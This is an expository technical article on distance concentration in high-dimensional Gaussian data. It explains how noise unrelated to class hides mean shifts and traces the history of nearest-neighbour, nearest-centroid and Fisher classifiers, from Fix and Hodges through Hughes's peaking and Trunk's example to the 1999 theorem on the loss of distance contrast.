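# Distance concentration in high-dimensional Gaussian data, and how variation unrelated to class hides class differences

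## The geometry of high-dimensional Gaussian samples

Distance concentration is the tendency of distances between random points to become nearly equal, relative to their average, as the number of coordinates grows. It matters in statistics and machine learning because many methods use distance to measure similarity. Some give a new sample the label of the closest stored sample, and others group samples that lie close together. When each sample consists of thousands of noisy measurements, the closest stored sample may be barely closer than the farthest, and variation unrelated to group can hide a small but real difference between two groups. The effect is part of the "curse of dimensionality", which *Distribution of Euclidean Distances Between Randomly Distributed Gaussian Points in n-Space* (Thirey and Hickman, 2015) traces to the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1957.

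The spread of distances in a dataset does not determine whether nearest neighbours are informative about class. Distances can be nearly equal while most of a sample's nearest neighbours still share its class, and they can vary widely while the neighbours carry no information about class, because the variation comes from something unrelated to it. Gaussian data can show either behaviour, and almost everything about its distances follows from adding up squared coordinate differences.

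### Feature vectors and the two-class model

A feature vector is a list of d numbers that describes one sample. In an example from Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability*, each coordinate records how active one gene is in a randomly selected person, and there are on the order of 10,000 genes. Such data often has far more features than samples. *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (Hall, Marron and Neeman, 2005) describes microarray studies that measured thousands to tens of thousands of genes. Because each measurement was expensive, these studies had only a few tens of samples, or at most the low hundreds.

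A standard Gaussian feature vector has d independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density at x is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x, so it depends on the distance of x from the origin but not on its direction. Stretching, rotating and shifting a standard Gaussian vector produces a general Gaussian vector with distribution N(μ, Σ), where μ is the mean and Σ is the d × d covariance matrix. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the features, and the other entries are the covariances between them. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the vector varies independently, and the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along those directions. The trace of Σ, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues and measures total variance.

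In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) model two equally likely classes as Gaussians, N(μ₀, Σ) and N(μ₁, Σ). The classes have the same covariance, so they differ only in their means. The mean shift is the vector Δ = μ₁ − μ₀, with length δ. Any other difference between two samples is non-class variation, which carries no information about the label.

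As a running example, let Σ be the identity matrix I, so that every feature has independent noise with unit variance, and let δ = 4 for every d. How the shift is divided among the features doesn't affect distances. At d = 1,000, each feature might shift by 0.126 standard deviations, or one feature might shift by 4 and the other 999 not at all. A rotation turns one arrangement into the other without changing the noise distribution or any distance.

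### Distances within one class

Take two independent samples X and Y from the same class in the running example.

- In each coordinate the difference Xᵢ − Yᵢ is normal, with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2.
- The square of that difference has mean 2. The fourth moment of a centred normal variable with variance s² is 3s⁴, here 12, so the square has variance 12 − 2² = 8.
- The d squares are independent, so their means add and their variances add. The squared distance ‖X − Y‖² has mean 2d and variance 8d.

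(A hint in Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, puts the variance of one squared difference at 3. That is a slip, and 8 is the right value.)

The spread of the distance follows from the spread of the squared distance, because a small change e in a quantity s changes √s by about e/(2√s). The squared distance has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d), so the distance has a standard deviation of about √(8d) / (2√(2d)), which equals 1. Two samples of one class therefore lie about √(2d) apart, with a standard deviation that stays near 1 as d grows.

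Thirey and Hickman derived the exact distribution. The distance r has density

2^(1−d) r^(d−1) exp(−r²/4) / Γ(d/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Its mean is 2Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2), and its variance is 2d minus the square of that mean. At d = 10 these come to 4.36 and 0.97, so the approximation is already good there. Even at d = 1 the variance is 0.73.

| d | √(2d) | standard deviation of the distance | relative spread | simulated mean distance, Wegner |
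|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.47 | 0.99 | 22% | 4.41 |
| 1,000 | 44.72 | 1.00 | 2.2% | 44.65 |
| 100,000 | 447.21 | 1.00 | 0.22% | 447.35 |

For the last column, Wegner generated 100 random points at each d and averaged over all pairs. The variances in the simulation were 1.10, 0.89 and 1.08, with no trend. At d = 1,000, about 95% of pairs are between 42.8 and 46.7 apart. The relative spread is 1/√(2d), so halving it takes four times as many features.

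Distance concentration depends little on the data being normally distributed. A sum of d independent terms grows like d, while its fluctuations grow like √d. Theorems published from 1999 onward build on this to give general conditions under which the contrast between near and far points is lost.

### Lengths and angles

The same sum, applied to one sample measured from its class mean, gives a squared length with mean d and variance 2d. The length is then about √d with a standard deviation near 0.71. Vershynin calls this the thin shell phenomenon. The density of a Gaussian is highest at its centre, yet there is so little volume near the centre in high dimension that practically no samples fall there. They lie in a shell of radius √d whose thickness does not grow. (The lecture slides by Hsu, in *High-dimensional Gaussians*, put the thickness at the order of d^(1/4), which is a looser bound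 than the truth.)

The angle between two independent centred samples also concentrates, around 90°. Their inner product ⟨X, Y⟩ is a sum of d products XᵢYᵢ, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so it has mean 0 and variance d. Wegner's simulated variances at the three dimensions in the table were 9.83, 1,022.83 and 101,435.71. The inner product is typically of size √d, and the product of the two lengths is about d, so the cosine of the angle is of order 1/√d. The angle therefore typically differs from 90° by about 18° at d = 10, 1.8° at d = 1,000 and 0.18° at d = 100,000.

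The right angles appear only after the data are centred by subtracting the mean. Raw measurements often share a large common mean, and vectors that all contain the same large component point in roughly the same direction, however many features there are.

Near-orthogonality also accounts for the √(2d). By the cosine rule,

‖X − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2⟨X, Y⟩,

and with the last term close to zero relative to the others, two sides of length √d at a right angle give a hypotenuse of √(2d). The variances fit as well. The two squared lengths contribute 2d each and the inner product contributes 4d, which makes the 8d found above, half of it from variation in length and half from variation in angle.

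Hall and colleagues plotted ten sets of three samples at each of four dimensions. Three points always lie in a plane, so they drew each set as a triangle in its own plane. At d = 2 the triangles have no particular shape. At d = 20 they are recognisably close to equilateral, and at d = 20,000 they nearly coincide with an equilateral triangle of side √(2d). For a larger fixed number of samples, the shape approaches a regular simplex as d grows, with all corners the same distance apart. Nearly all the remaining randomness is in the simplex's orientation.

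### Adding the mean shift

Now let X come from class 0 and Y from class 1. Their difference is Δ + W, where W is the noise, with variance 2 in every coordinate. Expanding the square gives

‖Y − X‖² = δ² + 2⟨Δ, W⟩ + ‖W‖².

The first term is a constant, the second has mean 0 and variance 8δ², and the third has the same distribution as the within-class squared distance, with mean 2d and variance 8d. The last two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the squared distance between classes has mean 2d + δ² and variance 8d + 8δ².

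With δ = 4, the shift adds 16 to the squared distance at any d, but the total squared distance grows with d. At d = 10, the typical distances are 4.5 within a class and 6.0 between classes, a gap larger than the standard deviation. At d = 1,000, they are √2,000 = 44.7 and √2,016 = 44.9, and the gap of 0.18 is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 1. If one independently picks a same-class pair and a mixed pair at this dimension, the same-class pair is closer only about 55% of the time. At d = 100,000, the gap shrinks to 0.018.

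Whether distances separate the classes therefore depends on how the shift grows with d. Hall and colleagues mostly assume that the average squared shift per feature converges to a positive constant, which makes δ² grow in proportion to d. If each of 1,000 features shifts by half a standard deviation, then δ² = 250 and the between-class distance is 47.4, nearly three standard deviations above the within-class distance. As more such features are added, the gap grows like √d while the standard deviation of the distances stays near 1. They note that the constant can be zero when only finitely many features differ between the classes, as in the running example, where δ stays at 4. In the limit, their simplex then has equal edges within and between classes. Hsu's slides put the threshold between these cases at a δ of order d^(1/4), above which samples of the same class reliably lie closer to each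 other than to samples of the other class.

### Unequal variances and effective dimension

Real features rarely have equal and independent noise. For a general Σ the derivation goes through almost unchanged in the coordinates of its eigenvectors. Along the i-th eigenvector two samples of one class differ by a normal variable with variance 2λᵢ, whose square has mean 2λᵢ and variance 8λᵢ². Adding these up gives a squared distance with

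mean 2 trace(Σ) and variance 8 trace(Σ²),

because trace(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. A mean shift again adds δ² to the expected value.

The standard deviation of the squared distance relative to its mean is √(8 trace(Σ²)) / (2 trace(Σ)). For the identity matrix this equals √(2/d). To write it as √(2/d_eff) for every Σ, define the effective dimension as

d_eff = (trace Σ)² / trace(Σ²).

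The effective dimension, d_eff, is the number of independent features with equal variance that would give the same relative spread of squared distances. It also determines the typical angle between samples. Vershynin shows that the mean squared inner product of two independent centred samples is trace(Σ²), so their cosine is typically about 1/√d_eff when d_eff is large.

Two cases at d = 1,000 show how uneven variance lowers the effective dimension. If half the features have variance 4 and half have variance 1, the trace is 2,500 and trace(Σ²) is 8,500. This moderate unevenness lowers the effective dimension only moderately, to 735. If one direction has variance 1,000 and the other 999 have variance 1, the trace is 1,999, but trace(Σ²) is about a million, almost all of it from the one strong direction, and the effective dimension is 4. Squared distances then have a relative spread of 71%,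 against 4.5% in the running example, so they do not concentrate. This spread may not help a classifier, because nearly all of it comes from a single direction that may have nothing to do with the classes.

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call the same quantity the participation ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues describe it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025). If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Making one of the zero eigenvalues slightly positive barely changes the ratio but raises the rank of the matrix to D + 1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies the ratio to embeddings, the vectors a network computes to represent texts, and notes that it ranges from 1, when all variation lies along a single line,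 to d, when variation is equal in every direction.

Plugging estimated eigenvalues into the formula gives too low a value when there are few samples, because the estimated eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones. Chun and colleagues find that, under fairly mild conditions, the reciprocal of this plug-in estimate is roughly the reciprocal of the true value plus one over the number of samples, with a further term if only some of the features are observed. A hundred samples from one class of the running example at d = 1,000 would thus give an estimate near 91. Chun and colleagues found the same bias in the 4,096-dimensional internal vectors of the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences per language. With a tenth of the sentences, the plug-in estimate was much too low, while their corrected estimator barely depended on the sample size.

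Measurement noise has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) works with averages of a language model's internal states. The error in these averages is about equal in all directions, so it adds about the same amount to every eigenvalue and pulls the estimate up towards d. The two biases need not cancel, so an effective dimension estimated from a small, noisy data set may be unreliable unless it is corrected for both. Splitting the data into independent halves and comparing them, as *Through the Looking Glass* does, removes the noise term, because errors in one half are unrelated to errors in the other.

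### Three classifiers and the best possible accuracy

Suppose each class has n labelled training samples, and let x be a new sample, called the query. Three rules recur in the literature on this problem.

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives x the label of the closest training sample, or the majority label among the k closest. It fits no parameters, and ordinary Euclidean distance weights every feature equally.

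The nearest-centroid classifier averages the training samples of each class and gives x the label of the closer average. Write μ̂₀ and μ̂₁ for the averages, Δ̂ for their difference μ̂₁ − μ̂₀ and m̂ for the point halfway between them. Then

‖x − μ̂₀‖² − ‖x − μ̂₁‖² = 2⟨Δ̂, x − m̂⟩,

so the rule comes down to the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The squared length of x, with all its noise, has dropped out.

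Fisher's rule is also linear, but it gives less weight to noisy directions and uses correlations between features. It chooses class 1 when ⟨Σ̂⁻¹Δ̂, x − m̂⟩ is positive, where Σ̂ is the covariance estimated from both classes together. But Σ̂ has rank at most 2(n − 1), so it has no inverse when d exceeds that number. In that case, Bickel and Levina use the Moore–Penrose inverse, which inverts only the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the remaining directions.

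We can judge these rules by comparing them with the best possible one. If the two distributions are known and the classes are equally likely, choosing the class with the higher density at x gives the lowest possible error rate. For the Gaussian model, the log density ratio is ⟨Σ⁻¹Δ, x − m⟩, where m is the midpoint of the true means. Classifying by its sign is Fisher's rule with the true parameters instead of estimates. When Σ = I, it is also the nearest-centroid rule with the true means.

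The best classifier predicts class 1 when the score ⟨Δ, x − m⟩ is positive. The derivation of its accuracy follows Balakrishnan's (2020) lecture notes in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*. In the running example, a sample from class 1 satisfies x − m = Δ/2 + Z, where Z is standard Gaussian noise. Its score is therefore δ²/2 + δg, where g is a standard normal variable. The classifier is correct when g > −δ/2, which happens with probability Φ(δ/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Class 0 gives the same value by symmetry. For δ = 4, the best accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%, and the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, is 2.3%.

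The result does not depend on the number of features. At d = 1,000, typical distances within and between classes differ by 0.4%, but if Δ is known, a classifier can project every sample onto the direction of Δ. Along that direction, the class means are 4 apart and the noise has standard deviation 1, as at d = 1. The projection removes the noise in the other 999 directions, which is squared and added when computing the distance between two samples.

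For a general Σ, δ is replaced by the Mahalanobis distance between the means, √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ), which measures the shift in units of the noise along it. In the data set with one direction of variance 1,000, a shift of length 4 perpendicular to that direction still allows a classification accuracy of 97.7%, no matter how much the high-variance direction dominates the distances.

Adding useless features cannot lower the best achievable accuracy. If a feature is pure noise, independent of the class and of the other features, its density is the same under both classes and cancels from the likelihood ratio. A more general argument does not require Gaussian data. Any rule for the original features can also be applied to the longer vector by ignoring the new features, so the best rule for the longer vector is at least as good.

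Adding a feature can improve the best accuracy even when that feature has no mean shift. For example, if one feature has a shift of 4, adding a second with no shift, whose noise has correlation 0.6 with the noise in the first, raises the squared Mahalanobis distance from 16 to 16/(1 − 0.6²) = 25 and the best accuracy from 97.7% to Φ(2.5) = 99.4%. The optimal rule uses the second feature to estimate part of the noise in the first and subtract it.

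The argument does not strictly require the generous assumption that the distributions are known. A 1978 paper co-written by the computer scientist Anil K. Jain extended it to finite training sets for Bayesian classifiers, provided the old features can be recovered from the new ones. Practical classifiers still often improve and then get worse as features are added, which the paper attributed mainly to their suboptimal use of the features.

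## 1951 to 1998: why extra features could make a classifier worse

The guarantees in the early theory of nearest neighbours hold for any number of features, provided there is enough training data, so the theory gave no reason to expect that extra features would be a problem.

### Nearest neighbours with unlimited data

*Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1951), a report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine, proposed nearest-neighbour classification for problems where the shape of the two distributions is unknown. The usual approach then was to assume a shape, typically two Gaussians with a common covariance, and estimate its parameters. Fix and Hodges warned that the results could be very bad if the assumption was far from true. They preferred to estimate the two densities at the point being classified, by counting the training samples of each class in a small region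 around it. The region has to shrink as the number of samples grows, so that the estimate doesn't average over places where the density is different, but slowly enough that the number of samples inside it keeps growing.

A region of fixed size may contain too few samples, so Fix and Hodges suggested fixing a number k instead and widening the region until it contains k samples from the two classes together. With equal class sizes, comparing the two counts is a majority vote. If k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero, the vote agrees with the best possible classifier with probability approaching 1. To prove this, they replaced every sample by its distance from the query, which reduces a problem with any number of features to one variable. They knew that their limit theorem did not describe behaviour at moderate sample sizes, and *Discriminatory Analysis* (Fix and Hodges, 1952) examined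 small samples.

A single neighbour already does fairly well in the limit. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, proved that with unlimited data the error rate of the rule with k = 1 lies between R and 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes error, and that no tighter bounds in terms of R are possible. The upper bound is less than twice the Bayes error. The argument is short:

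- Let η(x) be the probability that a sample at position x belongs to class 1. The best classifier errs at x with probability r(x), the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x).
- The nearest-neighbour rule errs when the query at x and its neighbour at x′ have different labels. Given the two positions the labels are independent, so this happens with probability η(x)(1 − η(x′)) + (1 − η(x))η(x′).
- As the training set grows, x′ approaches x. If η is continuous, the error probability approaches 2η(x)(1 − η(x)), which equals 2r(x)(1 − r(x)).
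- The average of r(x) over all queries is R, so the average of 2r(1 − r) is 2R(1 − R) minus twice the variance of r. It therefore cannot exceed 2R(1 − R).

In the running example R is 2.3%, so the bound is 4.4%. Averaging 2η(1 − η) over the two Gaussians gives the limit, 3.4%. Both figures are the same at d = 1,000 as at d = 1. More neighbours bring the limit closer to R. If the best classifier errs 10% of the time at every x, one neighbour gives a limiting error of 18%, three give 12.2% and five give 10.7%.

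Cover and Hart's proof assumed that the data had a density and that both the density and η were continuous almost everywhere. Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gave two short proofs that hold for every distribution. One is due to the statistician Charles Stone.

No proof can avoid the step in which the nearest neighbour x′ approaches the query x. At d = 1,000, with 1,000 training samples from the query's class, the nearest lies about 42 from the query and a typical one about 45. A standard large-deviation estimate shows that finding a neighbour at half the typical distance would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ samples. *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2024) bounds the expected error with m training samples by 2R plus a finite-sample term that vanishes as m grows. For data in a bounded region and a smooth η, the usual bound on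 that term shrinks like m^(−1/(d+1)). Halving this bound takes 2,048 times as much data at d = 10, and more than 10³⁰⁰ times as much at d = 1,000.

These figures are pessimistic for the running example, because η depends only on the position along Δ. A neighbour is informative if it is close to the query in that direction, however far away it is in the others. But Euclidean distance weights all 1,000 directions equally, and Cover and Hart's theorem doesn't establish how often the nearest neighbour is close along Δ.

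### Hughes's peak and the objections to it

Meanwhile, engineers building recognition systems noticed that adding measurements could reduce accuracy. *The peaking paradox*, an article on the pattern-recognition website 37steps, gives an example from 1969, when Ullmann classified characters using n-tuples (small groups of image points). Accuracy eventually fell as the number of n-tuples rose, but using more training samples fixed the problem.

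The engineer Gordon Hughes offered a general explanation in 1968. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprinted his paper and the exchange that followed. Hughes noted that every measurement has finite precision, so every sample falls into one of K cells. For example, ten measurements with ten possible values each give K = 10¹⁰. Each class has its own probability for each cell, and Hughes treated every set of probabilities as equally likely in advance. He then asked how accurate a classifier would be on average over all such problems.

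If the cell probabilities are known and the classes are equally common, the average accuracy with K cells is (3K − 2)/(4K − 2). It is 50% for a single cell, reaches 74.4% at K = 20 and approaches 75% as K grows. If the classifier instead has to estimate the probabilities from N training samples in total, using the share of each class's samples in each cell, average accuracy rises with K, peaks, and falls back towards 50%. When there are many more cells than samples, most cells are empty, and the classifier can only guess there.

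| training samples in total, N | best number of cells, K | average accuracy at that K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 58.33% |
| 20 | 4 | 67.91% |
| 100 | 8 | 71.61% |
| 500 | 17 | 73.45% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 73.90% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 75.00% |

Four yes-or-no features make 16 cells and five make 32, so in the model, average accuracy with 1,000 samples peaks between four and five features. But the peak is broad. Hughes had data from a system that used edge density to distinguish industrial from residential areas in aerial photographs, with 315 samples and 32 possible values. In his model, average accuracy for such a problem is 72.3%, barely below the maximum of 72.9% at 18 values.

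Two objections to Hughes's probability estimates appeared in 1969. Kenneth Abend and Thomas Harley pointed out that he had used raw frequencies. If s of a class's m samples fall in a cell, he estimated the cell's probability as s/m, but his own starting assumption implies (s + 1)/(m + K), where K is the number of cells. The difference matters when one class is more common. With classes in the ratio 80 to 20, Hughes's accuracy curves dip below 80%, which is worse than ignoring the measurements and always naming the common class. Balakrishnan Chandrasekaran and Harley proved that the corrected estimates never do worse than always naming the common class, and Hughes agreed that they were the right ones. When the classes are equally common, however, both estimates lead to the same decisions, so his main result still held. Abend and Harley also accepted that accuracy peaks as K increases, which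 experimenters had long observed, but they thought that in practical problems the peak occurred at a much higher K.

The surviving peak is puzzling because a classifier that uses its data optimally could ignore any added measurement. Van Campenhout (1978), in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy*, argued that the models Hughes compared were not comparable. According to 37steps, treating all probabilities as equally likely for K cells is inconsistent with doing so for K + 1 cells.

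The inconsistency appears even with one or two binary features. When the probabilities are known, Hughes's formula gives an average accuracy of 66.7% for one binary feature (two cells) and 71.4% for two (four cells). But using only the first feature in the four-cell problems gives an average of 62.9%, not 66.7%, because merging two cells averages out part of the difference between the classes. Moving along Hughes's curve therefore adds a feature but also replaces the original problem with one in which the old features are weaker. The drop in accuracy that practitioners saw was real, but his model doesn't explain it.

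Chandrasekaran had meanwhile found a model in which average accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as features are added, even with one training sample from class 1 and none from class 2. In his 1971 paper, also in Agrawala, the features are binary and independent within each class. The probability that a feature equals 1 is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each feature and class.

A new sample from class 1 matches the class 1 training sample on a given feature with probability 2/3, because a feature that is usually 1 in that class tends to be 1 in both samples. For a new sample from class 2, the probability is 1/2. With 100 features, the expected number of matches is about 67 for a class 1 sample and 50 for a class 2 sample, and a threshold near 58.5 classifies about 96% of samples correctly. Chandrasekaran cautioned that real measurements don't supply unlimited independent features.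 His model also assumes that each new feature separates the classes as well, on average, as the earlier ones.

### Trunk's example

In *A Problem of Dimensionality* (1979), G. V. Trunk of the US Naval Research Laboratory constructed a problem in which every feature carries some information, yet the error rate goes to one-half as features are added. His two classes are Gaussian with unit noise in every feature and means μ and −μ, where the i-th coordinate of μ is 1/√i. Each feature therefore separates the classes slightly less well than the one before.

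Suppose first that μ is known. The class means are 2‖μ‖ apart, so by the formula Φ(δ/2) for the best accuracy, the error rate is 1 − Φ(√H), where

H = ‖μ‖² = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d,

The sum H grows without limit, though only about as fast as the logarithm of d, and the error goes to zero.

Now suppose that μ has to be estimated from N training samples in total. Flipping the sign of the samples from the second class turns all N into samples with mean μ. Their average μ̂ has an error of variance 1/N in each coordinate. The rule chooses the first class when the score ⟨μ̂, x⟩ is positive. For a sample from that class the score has mean H, and each coordinate contributes a variance of

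(μᵢ² + 1/N)(μᵢ² + 1) − μᵢ⁴ = μᵢ² + μᵢ²/N + 1/N.

Summing over the coordinates gives (1 + 1/N)H + d/N, and treating the score as normal gives an error rate of about

1 − Φ( H / √((1 + 1/N)H + d/N) ).

The term d/N grows in proportion to the number of features, whether or not they are useful. H grows only logarithmically, more slowly than √(d/N), so the argument of Φ falls toward zero and the error rises toward 50% as features are added.

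| d | error, means known | error, N = 10 | error, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 38% | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007% | 48% | 33% |

With ten samples, the error is lowest at a little over 20 features, where it is 7.0%. The error still has a minimum with a thousand samples, but it occurs at thousands of features.

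The peak in accuracy depends on the order in which the features are added. 37steps' *Trunk's example* reports simulations in which randomly ordering the first 1,000 features removed it. In random order, H grows on average in proportion to d, so the formula's numerator grows like d and its denominator only like √d, and accuracy keeps improving until all 1,000 features are included. The final accuracy is the same as in the original order, but accuracy at small d is worse because the strongest features no longer come first. When the features were ranked by how well each separates the training data, far fewer were needed for good results than in random order, and accuracy varied somewhat irregularly but had no systematic peak.

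Trunk's classifier performs badly because it treats every estimated coordinate as equally reliable. A practitioner who knew Trunk's ordering of the features could give the later, weaker ones less weight. In simulations by 37steps, shrinking the later features removed the peak and improved the final accuracy.

### How accurate the nearest-centroid classifier is

Trunk's rule is a nearest-centroid classifier in which the midpoint between the class means is known to be zero. The same reasoning gives an approximate accuracy for any mean shift and any number of features, when each feature has unit noise and each class has n samples.

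Each estimated class mean has an error of variance 1/n in every coordinate. The estimated shift Δ̂ therefore equals the true shift Δ plus an error of variance 2/n per coordinate, and its squared length is about δ² + 2d/n. For a query from class 1, the score ⟨Δ̂, x − m̂⟩ has mean δ²/2. The noise in the query gives the score a standard deviation equal to the length of Δ̂. The classifier is correct when the score is positive, so

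accuracy ≈ Φ( δ² / (2√(δ² + 2d/n)) ).

This leaves out the error in the midpoint and a small part of the error in the mean score, but both matter little unless n is very small. Setting δ² = 4H and n = N/2 gives Trunk's formula, except for the factor 1 + 1/N.

The formula also has a geometric reading. The cosine of the angle θ between the estimated and the true shift is about δ/√(δ² + 2d/n), so the accuracy is Φ((δ/2) cos θ), and the best possible accuracy Φ(δ/2) corresponds to an angle of zero. For the running example at d = 1,000:

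| samples per class, n | length of the error in Δ̂ | angle between Δ̂ and Δ | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.1 | 74° | 71% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 48° | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 19° | 97% |

With ten samples per class, the error in the estimated shift is more than three times as long as the shift itself, but the classifier is still right 71% of the time. This is because a direction 74° from the true one still captures about a quarter of the shift, and the noise along it has standard deviation 1, as it does along any other direction.

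For a fixed δ, accuracy depends only on the ratio d/n. A hundred samples per class at d = 1,000 give the same 91% accuracy as ten samples per class at d = 100. If n stays at 10 while useless features are added, accuracy falls to 57% at d = 10,000 and 52% at d = 100,000. The Bayes error stays at 2.3%, so all of the additional error comes from not knowing the direction of Δ.

A new feature that shifts the class means by a increases δ² by a² and d by 1. It is worth adding only if it raises the argument of Φ, which is roughly proportional to δ²/√d when 2d/n is much larger than δ². A weak feature then does so only if a² exceeds δ²/(2d), half the average squared shift of the features already in use. Useless features never meet this condition, and neither do Trunk's later features, although each of them carries information. Fan and Fan extended this kind of analysis in 2008, in work on selecting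 features before classifying.

### Estimating the covariance as well

With d features, the covariance matrix in Fisher's rule has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries to estimate, or about half a million when d = 1,000. Chandrasekaran credits Allais with an early proof that, for correlated Gaussian measurements, accuracy can peak as features are added when a designer puts estimated parameters into the rule that would be best if the true values were known.

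In the Soviet Union, A. D. Deev and Šarūnas Raudys worked out how large this effect is. Classical theory fixes d and lets the number of samples grow, which makes the estimation error vanish. They instead let d and the total number of training samples N grow together at a fixed ratio, now called the proportional regime. For two equally large Gaussian classes with a common covariance, and d below N, the accuracy of Fisher's rule is approximately

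Φ( (δ/2) × √(1 − d/N) / √(1 + 4d/(δ²N)) ).

Here δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the means, which equals the ordinary distance in the running example. The denominator accounts for the error in estimating the means and, since N = 2n, is the same correction as in the nearest-centroid formula. The factor √(1 − d/N) accounts for the error in estimating Σ.

That factor comes from error in the estimated covariance matrix Σ̂. Fisher's rule gives the same decisions after any invertible linear change of features, so we can assume the true Σ is the identity. Its eigenvalues are then all 1, but the eigenvalues of Σ̂, which the rule divides by, are spread out, with some well above 1 and others close to zero. With γ = d/N, random matrix theory gives their average reciprocal as 1/(1 − γ) and their average squared reciprocal as 1/(1 − γ)³. The first number multiplies the mean of the classifier's score,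 and the square root of the second multiplies its standard deviation, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation changes by a factor of √(1 − γ). With twice as many samples as features, the mean doubles but the standard deviation grows by a factor of √8, so the argument of Φ falls to 71% of its value when Σ is known.

The running example at d = 1,000 shows how steep the cost becomes as N approaches d.

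| samples per class, n | d/N | nearest centroid | Fisher's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510 | 0.98 | 96.3% | 59.9% |
| 600 | 0.83 | 96.6% | 77.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 97.0% | 90.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 97.4% | 95.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 97.7% | 97.4% |

The nearest-centroid rule does better in this comparison because the features in the example are independent with equal variance, so Fisher's rule has nothing to correct. When the noise is correlated or unequal, Fisher's rule can do better, but only if its correction more than makes up for a factor of √(1 − d/N). This is hard when N is only slightly larger than d, because the factor is then small.

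At d = N the formula predicts 50% accuracy, and simulations show the same breakdown. On Trunk's problem with 25 samples per class, 37steps found a sharp spike in the error of Fisher's rule at exactly 50 features, the total number of samples. Near that point the smallest estimated eigenvalues are almost zero, so the rule gives its largest weights to directions in which the training samples happened to vary little. The nearest-centroid classifier had a lower error than Fisher's rule throughout. It also had a lower error than a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest gap.

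The formula does not apply when d is greater than N. Bickel and Levina later analysed the pseudo-inverse version of the rule for that case and found good reasons to ignore the correlations between features altogether.

The accuracy of Fisher's rule can peak and then fall as features are added, even when every feature is equally useful. With 200 training samples and independent features that each shift the class means by 0.2 standard deviations, δ² = 0.04d. The argument of Φ in the Deev–Raudys formula is then proportional to √(d(1 − d/N)), which is largest at d = N/2. Fisher's rule reaches 63.5% accuracy with 20 features and 71.8% with 100, but falls back to 63.5% with 180. The nearest-centroid classifier, trained on the same samples, reaches 64.2%, 79.3% and 86.3% with these numbers of features. With 180 features, Fisher's rule has to estimate 16,290 variances and covariances from the 200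 samples, although none of these estimates are necessary in this problem.

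## 1999 to 2009: theorems on the loss of distance contrast

During the 1990s, database researchers built index structures that group stored records by location, so that a nearest-neighbour search can skip groups far from the query. With ten or more features, these structures often ran slower than a plain scan of every record. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues asked whether such searches gave useful answers at all. If the nearest record is barely nearer than the rest, a small measurement error could have made almost any of them the nearest.

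### The theorem and its proof

Draw a query and n data points at random, and let D be the distance from the query to one of the points. Here n counts all the stored points, and it stays fixed while d grows. Suppose that for some exponent p > 0

Var(D^p) / (E[D^p])² → 0 as d → ∞.

The left-hand side is the relative variance. Under this condition, for every ε > 0, the probability that

D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min

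tends to 1, where D_min and D_max are the distances to the nearest and farthest of the n points. The features need not be independent, and D can be any non-negative function of two points. The proof is short:

- Divide D^p by its mean. The result, V, has mean 1, and its variance v is the relative variance.
- By Chebyshev's inequality, V differs from 1 by more than η with probability at most v/η².
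- The probability that this happens for at least one of the n points is at most nv/η², whether or not the distances are independent. It goes to zero because n is fixed.
- Otherwise, D_max^p / D_min^p is at most (1 + η)/(1 − η). Choosing η so that this equals (1 + ε)^p and taking the p-th root gives the result.

(The published proof uses a limit theorem instead of the third step and loses the exponent p on the way, a slip that taking the root repairs.)

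For Gaussian data and Euclidean distance, the relative variance at p = 2 is 2 divided by the effective dimension, so the condition holds exactly when the effective dimension grows without limit.

The third step also shows why the number of points matters. With more points, one is more likely to lie unusually near or far. In the running example, the distances from one query to the points of its own class are about √(2d), with a standard deviation of 0.87, which is below 1 because all these distances share the same query. The relative contrast of n such distances is the farthest minus the nearest, divided by the nearest.

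| d | 100 points | 1,000 points | 1,000,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 49% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 13% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

Using ten thousand times as many points only about doubles the contrast. This low contrast affects approximate search, which saves time by accepting any point that is at most, say, 20% farther away than the nearest one. At d = 1,000 with 1,000 points, every point in the class typically qualifies.

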